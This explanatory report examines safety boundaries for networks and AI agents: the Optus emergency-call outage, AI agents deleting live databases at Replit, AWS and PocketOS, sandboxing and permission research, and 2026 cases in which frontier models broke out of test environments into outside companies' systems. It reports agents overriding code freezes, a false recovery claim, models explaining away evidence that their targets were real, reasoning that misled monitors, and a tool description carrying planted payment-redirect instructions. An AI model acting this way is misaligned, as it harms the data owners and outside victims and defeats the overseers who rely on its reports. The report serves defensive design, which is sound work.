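A call to an ambulance often can't wait a few minutes, though almost everything else a network carries can. In September 2025, emergency calls failed on the network of the Australian company Optus while ordinary calls still worked, so a safeguard that monitors only ordinary calls isn't enough.

Optus and its contractor Nokia had successfully upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls. For the sixteenth, engineers took a gateway out of service shortly after midnight on 18 September without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls were soon rerouted, but most emergency calls were not. TelSoc's *News and Events* reports that Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage for the Optus board, counted 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero, the emergency number, of which only 150 connected. Almost 14 hours into the outage, Optus ordered the gateway back on, and service returned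 within minutes. Information Age (2026) reports that the outage has been linked to two deaths.

As at Rogers, earlier changes had succeeded and this one was rated low risk, in this case "no impact". But engineers had not isolated the equipment in the previous six upgrades of this type. This time, an engineer who had doubts isolated it as a precaution, so the earlier successes were evidence about a different procedure.

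Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about system failures, objects that the engineer that night correctly followed a procedure that three reviewers had approved, and that the document itself omitted the missing step. The objection is persuasive, and it suggests that a fourth reviewer would have added little. A gateway that could not be taken out of service until test emergency calls had succeeded over another path would have stopped the work regardless of what was in the document.

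An ordinary timed commit would probably not have helped, because the engineers never lost access and would have confirmed the change. Two alerts fired in the first hour or so, and Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the work. Checks after the change showed call failures rising, but nobody noticed. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that the chief executive admitted Optus did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls got through. Its existing monitoring combined the whole country into one figure, which hid a 75% failure rate in the affected regions.

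The confirmation therefore has to depend on emergency calls in each region. At the outage's average rate, there would have been about seven attempted calls in ten minutes, of which about five would have failed, more than enough to justify a reversal. But people make fewer calls after midnight, and a thinly populated region might have none in ten minutes. The operator would then have to use a longer timer or arrange test calls with the emergency call centre. Under Australian rules, carriers must keep non-genuine calls to a minimum, so the regulator would need to agree to the number of test calls.

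When a phone's own network can't connect an emergency call, the phone is supposed to switch to another company's network. At Optus, this worked for only 66 of the 605 attempts. At Rogers, the radio masts kept transmitting while the core network was down, so many phones stayed attached to a network that could not carry their calls. A carrier could shut down the masts to make phones switch to another network, but only if its management network still works.

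Optus had cut how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call, from 600 seconds to 10, because some Google phones could not retry after a failed call. Other Australian carriers use between 150 and 600 seconds. The shorter time was a reasonable fix for that fault, but it appears to have made phones less likely to fall back to another network during the outage. An AI agent told to reduce failed calls on those Google phones might easily have chosen the same setting. To catch the side effect, a verifier would need a rule about emergency calls during an outage and a model of how different phones behave.

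Australian law requires a carrier to give callers access to the emergency service, whatever technology it uses and whoever made the change. In July, ACMA (2026), the communications regulator, took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The court has yet to decide whether Optus broke the law. This duty is clearer than the "appropriate" robustness required by the EU's AI Act, and a carrier couldn't escape it by blaming an AI agent. But penalties don't always prevent a repeat. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023, less than two years before this one.

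Regular testing can find some faults earlier. Like the steam valve in the chemical plant, the fallback between networks can fail without anyone noticing. In October 2025, Telstra reported that some older Samsung phones might be unable to reach Triple Zero through Vodafone's network when the other two networks were down. A software update could not fix about 49,000 of them, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). One failed call led to the investigation that uncovered the fault. Australia has since arranged end-to-end tests of the emergency system every six months, but a carrier may change its network every night, so a fault introduced the day after a test could go undetected for almost six months. Carriers would need to repeat the relevant tests after each change that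 could affect emergency calls.

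## AI agents with access to live cloud systems

Companies now use AI agents to write software, repair faults and manage servers, and in several cases an agent has deleted something that people were using. A router can undo a bad change because it keeps a copy of its old settings, but if an agent deletes a cloud database, there may be no copy to restore.

### Deletions at Replit and AWS

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system, but the agent deleted the live database anyway (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, the lost data included 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters before the deletion.

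The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model produces an account of its past actions in the same way as any other text.

The agent could delete live data because the app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had full access to it. SaaStr had not realised this, and found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion "should never be possible" and began automatically separating development and live databases.

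According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads from a read-only copy. It can still affect the live database indirectly, because when a user publishes an app and approves the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, Replit applies them to the live one too. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the live data in that column is lost. Replit flags risky changes and lets users try them on a copy first, but keeping the data safe still depends on the user reading the prompt properly.

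The second case happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December. Four unnamed sources said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

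These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and Amazon said that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The agent chose the deletion, and the engineer's role allowed it. A person with that role could have done the same, as Amazon said, but an engineer usually knows what a live system is for, so a role that has caused no trouble for years can become dangerous when an agent uses it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no error rates.

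The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report that Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure. Internal documents reportedly linked the incidents to AI tools before someone deleted that explanation. This secondhand account is weak evidence about the cause.

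### A token left on a laptop

A better documented case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. An AI agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a login problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked.

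Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a password for software, on the user's computer. The token covered the customer's entire Railway account, although tokens with narrower access existed. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted them immediately.

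PocketOS's chief executive blamed Railway's design more than the AI model because a single API call could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data within days and now applies the 48-hour delay to the API too.

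| Case | Instruction or default that failed to prevent it | What made the deletion possible | Boundary that would have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The code freeze | One database for development and live use, with full access for the agent | A separate live database that the agent's account cannot change |
| AWS | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Amazon | An engineer's role with more permissions than intended | A role for the agent that cannot delete live systems |
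| PocketOS | No destructive commands unless asked | An account-wide token within the agent's reach | A token that works only in the test environment |

### One delete request through six layers

Suppose an ambulance service runs its dispatch software in the cloud, with a live database and a test copy. An engineer asks an AI agent to repair the test copy. The agent decides to delete it and start again, but because of a mistake in a configuration file, it sends a request to delete the live database instead.

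The cloud provider first checks which account sent the request. If the agent has its own account, the engineer can give it only the permissions the task needs, a principle called least privilege. This account can change only the test copy, so the provider rejects the request. As at the dam, this check fails if the agent uses a person's login.

The next layer is refusal by default, which means the cloud rejects any action that nobody has explicitly allowed. With a list of forbidden actions, engineers would have to think of every harmful action in advance. A list that forbids "delete database" might still allow the agent to delete the disk that stores the database, or to overwrite every record with a blank.

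A policy engine, a separate program that works as a reference monitor, can add rules that depend on circumstances. For example, a company could enforce a code freeze by having the engine block every change to a live system from an agent's account until Monday. Every request has to pass through the engine, including those that come through old programming interfaces.

But the agent might look for another way in, as it did at PocketOS. Isolation limits what it can find. A container is a closed-off environment in which a program sees only the files that someone has put there. If the engineer's token isn't among them, the agent can't use it. Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let the agent out. A virtual machine has its own operating system and separates the agent more strongly, but usually takes more memory and starts more slowly.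 (Attestation, cryptographic evidence of which software and configuration a machine has loaded, can help to confirm that the right container is running.)

If a token ends up in the container anyway, network restrictions can stop the agent from using it to reach the live system. They work well if the test and live systems have different addresses. If the cloud takes commands for both at the same address, a simple firewall can't block one without blocking the other, so the engineer needs a proxy that reads each request. Someone also has to check that the restrictions are in place, since several AI developers found in 2026 that their test environments were connected to the internet by mistake.

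If the request gets through all of this, recoverable deletion limits the damage. The cloud marks the database as deleted but keeps the data for a set time, such as 48 hours. The agent must not be able to shorten that time or permanently delete the data early, and at least one backup should belong to a different account. Dispatchers still lose their database as soon as the deletion takes effect, and recovery can be slow, so the ambulance service needs a standby copy or a paper procedure until someone restores the database. Some data, such as a password someone published by accident, has to disappear immediately, so people need a separate way to delete it permanently.

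Six layers provide much less protection if one administrator's password controls all of them. An agent that found this password could widen its own permissions, edit the rules and empty the bin. Each layer should also keep its own log. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs at every stage of an agent's work. The Replit agent's false statement about recovery shows why operators shouldn't rely on what an agent reports.

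### What a proof about permissions covers

An engineer can test the agent's account by trying to delete a live database, preferably one that holds dummy data. This negative test covers a single request, and large organisations may have thousands of access rules that interact. For example, the ambulance service might have these three:

1. The agent may make any change to the test copy.
2. Members of the maintenance group may delete any database whose name begins with "dispatch".
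3. The agent belongs to the maintenance group.

Each rule looks harmless, but together they let the agent delete the live database, "dispatch-live". Somebody may have added the third rule months later so that the agent could read a maintenance log.

Formal analysis finds such combinations by translating the rules into logic. The engineer writes down what must never happen:

allowed(request) ∧ account = agent ∧ action = delete ∧ target is live

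A program called a solver then looks for any request that makes the whole statement true. Here it finds one, a request from the agent to delete "dispatch-live". If the engineer removes the third rule and the solver shows that no such request exists, that proof covers every possible request, including requests that name databases nobody has created yet. Amazon has used this method for years in Zelkova, a tool that analyses access rules for its cloud.

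The proof covers only the rules and the engineer's question. That question was only about deletion, so the agent might still be able to overwrite the database. The proof also depends on the cloud applying its rules correctly, and it doesn't cover other people's credentials. Even if PocketOS had proved that its agent's own account couldn't delete anything, the agent would still have succeeded with the token it found.

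### AgentBound

Agents often reach files, databases and websites through MCP servers, small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers usually run with all the permissions of the person who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that puts each server in a container and blocks any access that nobody has allowed.

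The permission model resembles the one on Android phones. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that states which of 18 capabilities it needs, such as reading files, running commands or using the network. The user then limits each capability to a particular folder or web address. If a server needs to read files, the container can give it read-only access to one folder. A firewall inside the container blocks all addresses that are not on the allowed list.

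Somebody has to write the manifests, so the researchers had language models do it. One model drafted five versions from each server's source code, and a stronger model merged them. They tried this on 296 of the 300 most popular servers in a public directory, and then checked the results in two ways:

- They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. Seventeen were accepted, four were rejected, four were still under discussion, and the rest got no answer. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is 17 out of 21.
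- Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The models agreed with them on 787 of 816 individual capabilities, or 96.4%.

With only 21 verdicts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who answered were typical. The second figure also overstates the system's accuracy, because one wrong capability can break a server or leave it with too much access. Only 28 of the 48 manifests, or 58%, matched completely. Most errors were on the safe side. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the models left out a capability that the researchers had included, which would cause a needless refusal. In the other six, they granted an extra one.

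The container adds roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server starts, and less than a millisecond on average to each operation after that. An agent that already waits seconds for a language model won't be noticeably slower.

The researchers also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, five got through, and the result for the last depended on which of its several attacks it used. One of the blocked servers posed as a map service and secretly sent its requests to another address. One that got through was supposed to tell the time, but its description contained instructions for the AI model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. In that attack, no server exceeded its permissions, so AgentBound had nothing to block. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the system also depends on the container software, Docker, having no exploitable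 flaws.

The AgentBound paper cites the Replit deletion as a reason for building the system, but AgentBound might not have prevented it. A firewall rule that lets an agent connect to a database allows requests to delete every record as well as requests to read one, so the database's own permissions have to block the deletion. Similarly, a server that may write to a folder can normally delete files in it. AgentBound also guards only MCP servers, so it would not intercept a command that an agent ran directly through a built-in terminal, as may have happened at PocketOS.

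AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, checks an agent's actions against rules written by an engineer. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to run code (trigger) that deletes files (condition), AgentSpec asks the user first (response). In their tests, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, and each check took milliseconds. Rules written by a language model identified about 87% of the risky code. These are good results for a safety net, but AgentSpec can only stop code that matches its rules, and dangerous code can take endless forms. Missing roughly a tenth of the dangerous cases is far too many for the only barrier in front of a live database. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the database, the deletion fails whether or not a rule matches the code.

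### Human approval as a boundary

After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review is a real barrier if the cloud system blocks the change until a second person confirms it from their own account. The level of protection then depends on how carefully that person checks the request.

People who see many requests tend to approve them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a reviewer who almost never finds a problem may stop looking, much as doctors learn to dismiss drug alerts.

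Suppose an ambulance service's agent makes 200 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 would do serious damage. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request needs 100 minutes a day and sees a dangerous one about once every five days. Few people would stay attentive. The service will do better if it lets the agent work freely inside a container and asks a person only about actions that affect something outside it. Anthropic found that this kind of isolation cut approval requests by 84% in its own use. With that reduction, the reviewer would spend 16 minutes a day on 32 requests, and the dangerous ones should still be among them.

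The reviewer also needs facts that don't come from the agent. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example from insurance. Software finds three separate problems with a property worth $8.2 million, an AI agent summarises them as "one material issue", and a junior employee approves the policy based on the summary. A request to delete a database could mislead in the same way if it said only "remove unused test copy". The cloud system can show the reviewer the database's name, how many records it holds and when an application last used it.

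### Approvals that no longer fit the facts

An approval that is valid when given can become invalid before anyone acts on it. In Bhadane and colleagues' main example, an AI agent is allowed to approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the payment now needs senior review.

The same can happen with a deletion. At 14:00 an engineer approves the removal of a spare database that no application is using. At 14:20 the main dispatch database fails, and a colleague switches the ambulance service to the spare. At 14:30 the agent carries out the deletion, which stops the dispatch system even though the agent has permission and the engineer approved the removal.

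The controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose stores each approval together with the facts it relied on. If one of those facts changes, the approval lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the fact changes back. The controller checks the facts again immediately before the action. A separate program holds the password for the target system, so the agent can't skip the check. The facts must not change between the final check and the action, or the action could still rest on outdated information. For the spare database, the check and the deletion could be a single command that deletes the database only if no application is connected.

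The test of the design used 42 scripted cases and no live AI model. In 15 of them, an approval later became invalid. A simpler system that checked each request only once missed all 15. The new controller held back 14 of the actions and arranged compensation for the other, which was already under way when the facts changed.

This comparison shows that the design works as intended, but it shows very little about how much the design would help in practice. The researchers wrote the cases and the rules themselves, and they chose a baseline that could not check twice. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine that checked the amount just before payment would have detected the $7,200. Two of the four authors also work for a company that sells such controls.

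The controller also sent more proposed actions to a person, 14 of 43 compared with 5 for the simpler system, which could make approval fatigue worse. In a separate set of five cases, a version that cancelled an approval after any change cancelled all five because of irrelevant changes, while the version that tracked only the relevant facts cancelled none. But the researchers had listed the relevant facts in advance. If the ambulance service's engineers forget to list "no application is using this database", the 14:00 approval stays valid and the controller allows the deletion.

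## The 2026 test-environment breaches and the US response

Layers of isolation protect an ambulance service's database only if someone has put them in place. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had believed that the test environments were cut off from the internet.

These tests measure how well a new model can attack computers, so its developer knows what safeguards the model needs before release. The model typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide the model's full ability. People outside the test are then protected mainly by the isolation of the test environment.

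### What the four companies disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in an environment supplied by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet connection, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's live data.

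Anthropic began looking for breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed one. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days, the earliest from April. The two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August. The first search had missed it by leaving out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

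Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, which Google confirmed in September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). On 5 August, Meta announced a similar breach of one outside service. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributes the open connection to an error by Irregular, which was also Meta's evaluation partner.

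Tests at three developers failed in much the same way because they relied on one supplier, just as two pressure sensors can fail together if the same technician miscalibrates both. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Without full agreement, each side can easily assume that the other has checked the network.

OpenAI's case differed because its test environment was partly isolated. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that many of the test containers had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package service that did. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The package service had become part of the security mechanism,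 although it was a general-purpose product with far more functions than Anderson's small, fully analysable checker.

| Company | Boundary the testers believed they had | What was in place | How the gap came to light | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet access | An open connection | Searches of past test runs in July and August | About three months for the earliest April case, seven for the January one |
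| OpenAI | No internet access except through controlled services | A package service with exploitable flaws | A security alert on 19 July led to a full investigation | 54 days after the first unintended access |
| Google | No internet access | An open connection | Irregular says the developers concerned were told in late July | About two months or more |
| Meta | No internet access | An open connection | Meta announced the breach on 5 August | Not established |

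OpenAI missed several chances during the 54 days. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to a test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and recorded 19 actions that it had not authorized. ComplexDiscovery rightly distinguishes this from an escape, because the network was working as designed and the models exceeded only the scope of their task.

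### Telling a model that it has no internet access

Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was a policy statement, because it could protect outside companies only by influencing what a model chose to do, not by blocking network connections. It was also a poor one, since it described the environment wrongly and forbade nothing. A model that found a working connection had no rule against using it, and the prompt had given it a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

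In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly been misled. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack. A model's decision to stop once is therefore weak evidence that it will stop again.

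Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The company is cautious about applying these figures to real systems. Still, even the lowest safety integrity level allows a protective function to fail at most 10% of the times it is needed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new sentence is still a policy statement, but it is better because it remains a clear instruction even when the network is misconfigured. Anthropic's experiments suggest that such wording matters, because Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

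The misconfigured network had no effective backup safeguard. Anthropic admits it had relied mostly on the environment being configured correctly. The usual filters were off, and no real-time monitoring was in place that could have stopped the runs, although each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Once the connection was open, the outside companies had to rely on the model's restraint and their own security. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

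### Control incidents and near-misses

The US government responded on 16 October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and they are meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

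A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A test environment accidentally connected to the internet would probably qualify if no model had yet used the connection.

The document's definition of a control incident extends beyond computer break-ins to cases such as an agent manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways. It would be a control incident if the dam's AI agent got round its limits and opened the spillway gate on its own initiative, but not if an attacker had directed it to do so by planting an instruction in a maintenance note. An operator should investigate both cases, since the river would rise just as fast in either.

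The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, which would include most utilities that use such agents. NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
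| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit unwanted activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Check containment, and strengthen it, before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

### Limiting access before work begins

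The first practice starts with least privilege. Anthropic's models needed to reach a practice target, but their machines could reach the whole internet. At OpenAI, many test workloads shared one login to the package service. A shared login makes it hard to revoke one agent's access without affecting the others, or to tell from the service's log which agent did what. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving that login to new workloads.

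The agencies also recommend limiting an agent to a strict list of approved network addresses (an allowlist) where possible, and routing any connection it needs through a monitored gateway. If the AI that runs the heating network needed a weather forecast, the gateway would allow connections to the forecasting service, block all others, and record each attempt.

A test environment that should be sealed has an empty allowlist, so any successful outside connection proves that something is wrong, and a simple program can check for one. If equipment outside the test environment had recorded the connections and triggered an alarm, Anthropic could have found its gap the first time a model used it.

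A gateway can have flaws, as OpenAI's package service did, so a separate firewall should restrict which addresses the gateway can reach. An agent that took over the heating company's gateway could then contact only the forecasting service. OpenAI similarly recommends several independent controls for each security objective, with continual retesting, because harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap.

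Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports Irregular's view that a full test of a model's hacking ability requires internet access. The allowlist matters more in those tests because testers can't disconnect the model from the internet. Testers also need to check whether the names they invent are already in use. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that a fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real internet domain.

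The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models reached an industrial control network in an isolated laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, so operators must design their boundaries for capable adversaries.

Under the second practice, which covers people, organisations should agree in advance on what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems.

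### Stopping an agent automatically

Under the first practice, developers should also write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and build systems to enforce it automatically. A rule such as "if a sealed test reaches the internet, end the test" would have spared OpenAI's on-call staff a difficult judgement on 27 June. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

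Ending a test usually wastes only time and computing power, but a utility that adopts the practice also needs a fallback, such as the heating network's fixed curve.

The shutdown also has to cover every running copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the main model's family by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Before an emergency, an operator needs an up-to-date list of its agents, including any that a vendor runs on its behalf.

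### Testing the monitors

The fourth practice calls for validation because a monitor can fail silently, like the steam valve in the chemical plant. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its own incidents. Those that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But a set of monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

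A monitor therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as the gateway's record of connections. Testing the monitor on past incidents is useful but overstates how well it works, because its designers already know what to look for. They should also test it on new kinds of forbidden behaviour.

The people who receive the alerts need testing too. OpenAI's tool worked on 27 June, but the failure was in the decision that followed. A utility could trigger a realistic practice alert without telling the night shift in advance, then measure how long it takes someone to stop the agent.

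### Checking containment before agents resume

OpenAI's July restart shows why the seventh practice is necessary. After the models' activity took down the package service, staff removed the shared login, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew of and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The models regained internet access the next day through a different flaw.

A negative test of the repaired routes would probably have passed. Such tests can confirm that known flaws are fixed but may not find undiscovered ones, so the practice also calls for stronger containment. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Removing a service eliminates its undiscovered flaws along with the known ones, although the tests then have to run without it.

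Someone also needs to be responsible for the decision to restart. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the guidance recommends that senior executives be more involved in pausing and restarting projects, after hearing about the risks. This would help only if the executives saw the test results, because a general assurance that staff had "fixed" the service would have supported OpenAI's restart on 7 July.

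### Using AI to monitor AI

Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. Johnson reports that the federal guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. Critics also ask why Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a few small organisations, including METR, for outside reviews instead of using established cybersecurity firms. The guidance recommends independent external auditors.

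Developers have reason to use AI monitors because reviewing every run by hand would take too long. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A person who spent five minutes on each run would need about 11,750 hours, or more than six working years. Five minutes is also very little time to review a run that lasts a day. In the larger search, a first scan narrowed 481 million records to 9.2 million, and Anthropic used Claude to review those.

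The Mythos 5 result shows why AI monitors need a simpler control behind them, such as a firewall. The AI-based guards that Bloomfield and Rushby accept need one too.

Infrastructure operators often have far fewer actions to check. If the heating network's AI changes the temperature every ten minutes, it sends 144 commands a day. A conventional program can compare all of them with fixed limits, and a person can read every command it rejects. An operator whose agent searches files and writes code all day will have more trouble checking its actions.

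### The organisations that were broken into

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the government's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The summer's events support this concern. Some victims learned of a break-in only because a developer searched its own records months later, and the practices don't require developers to search. The eighth practice calls for coordination with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so victims can't enforce it.

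If a test agent had entered a water company's control system in April, an apology in July would be of limited use. The company would need to know which accounts the agent used, what it read and which commands it sent. It would also have to compare every setting with a trusted copy, because a changed alarm limit might cause no trouble until the next fault. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests checking whether an incident plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

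NIST has begun work on the division of responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces Internal Report 8621, which records the views of more than 400 participants at a May meeting held before the companies disclosed these breaches. NIST's plans include updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) notes that the federal plan behind the meeting called for limiting the effects of AI failures on critical services and infrastructure.

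An infrastructure company could require its AI suppliers to report any control incident promptly and hand over the relevant logs. That requirement would not bind a developer it has no contract with, so the company also needs to be able to detect an intruding agent itself.

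## Verifying containment during operation at a water utility

The AI developers whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 had believed their test environments were sealed. An operator can avoid the same mistake by regularly checking its boundaries while the AI is running.

In this invented example, a water utility supplies a hilly town through six pumping stations. An AI agent schedules the pumps to run mostly when electricity is cheap. At the main station, the agent may write to only two of the controller's 400 data points: the pump schedule and the target level of a storage tank, which it may set between 2.0 and 3.5 metres. A gateway, a small computer between the agent and the controller, checks every command before forwarding it. If the agent stops, the controller switches the pumps on and off at fixed water levels, which costs more in electricity but keeps the town supplied.

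### 02:40: the heartbeat stops

Every ten seconds, the agent's server sends the controller a short signal called a heartbeat. A watchdog timer in the controller counts down from 30 seconds and restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. At 02:40 the server freezes. Half a minute later the timer runs out, and the controller switches to its fixed levels and alerts the night operator, who restarts the server.

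The right timer length depends on the process. *The Importance of Time*, an engineering note from the chip maker Analog Devices, states that the interval between checks plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time the process allows. The fastest hazard at this station is a tank that can overflow in 90 seconds. The controller would need up to 30 seconds to detect a frozen agent and 26 to stop the flow, for a total of at most 56 seconds. The ten-minute limit that suited the heating network would be far too long here.

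A heartbeat shows that a program on the server is running and that the connection works. It may not show that the agent is working, because one part of the software can keep sending heartbeats for hours after the part that plans the pumping has crashed. The utility therefore has the planning software send the heartbeat itself, along with the time of the latest tank reading it used. If that reading is more than a minute old, the controller doesn't restart the timer. This check doesn't detect bad plans made from fresh data.

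### 05:30: comparing live permissions with the approved list

The head of operations has signed a list of everything the agent's account may do. Each morning a small program compares that list with the active permissions in the gateway and the controller. Today it finds that the controller would let the agent's account change the chlorine dose, which the list does not allow. A contractor had copied an engineer's permissions to the wrong account during a repair last night. The gateway would still have blocked such a command, but the utility had lost one of its two barriers without knowing it.

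The program removes the extra permission from the agent's account at once and alerts an engineer. Automatic removal is sensible here because the station can run without the agent. For people's accounts, the program only raises an alarm, because an engineer may have been given wider access to deal with an emergency.

A daily comparison misses any permission that someone grants after one check and withdraws before the next, so the controller should also report each change as it happens. The daily check then catches unreported changes that are still in effect. It can't detect a mistake in the approved list. If the head of operations signed a list that included permission to change the chlorine dose, the controller's permissions would match the list and the check would pass.

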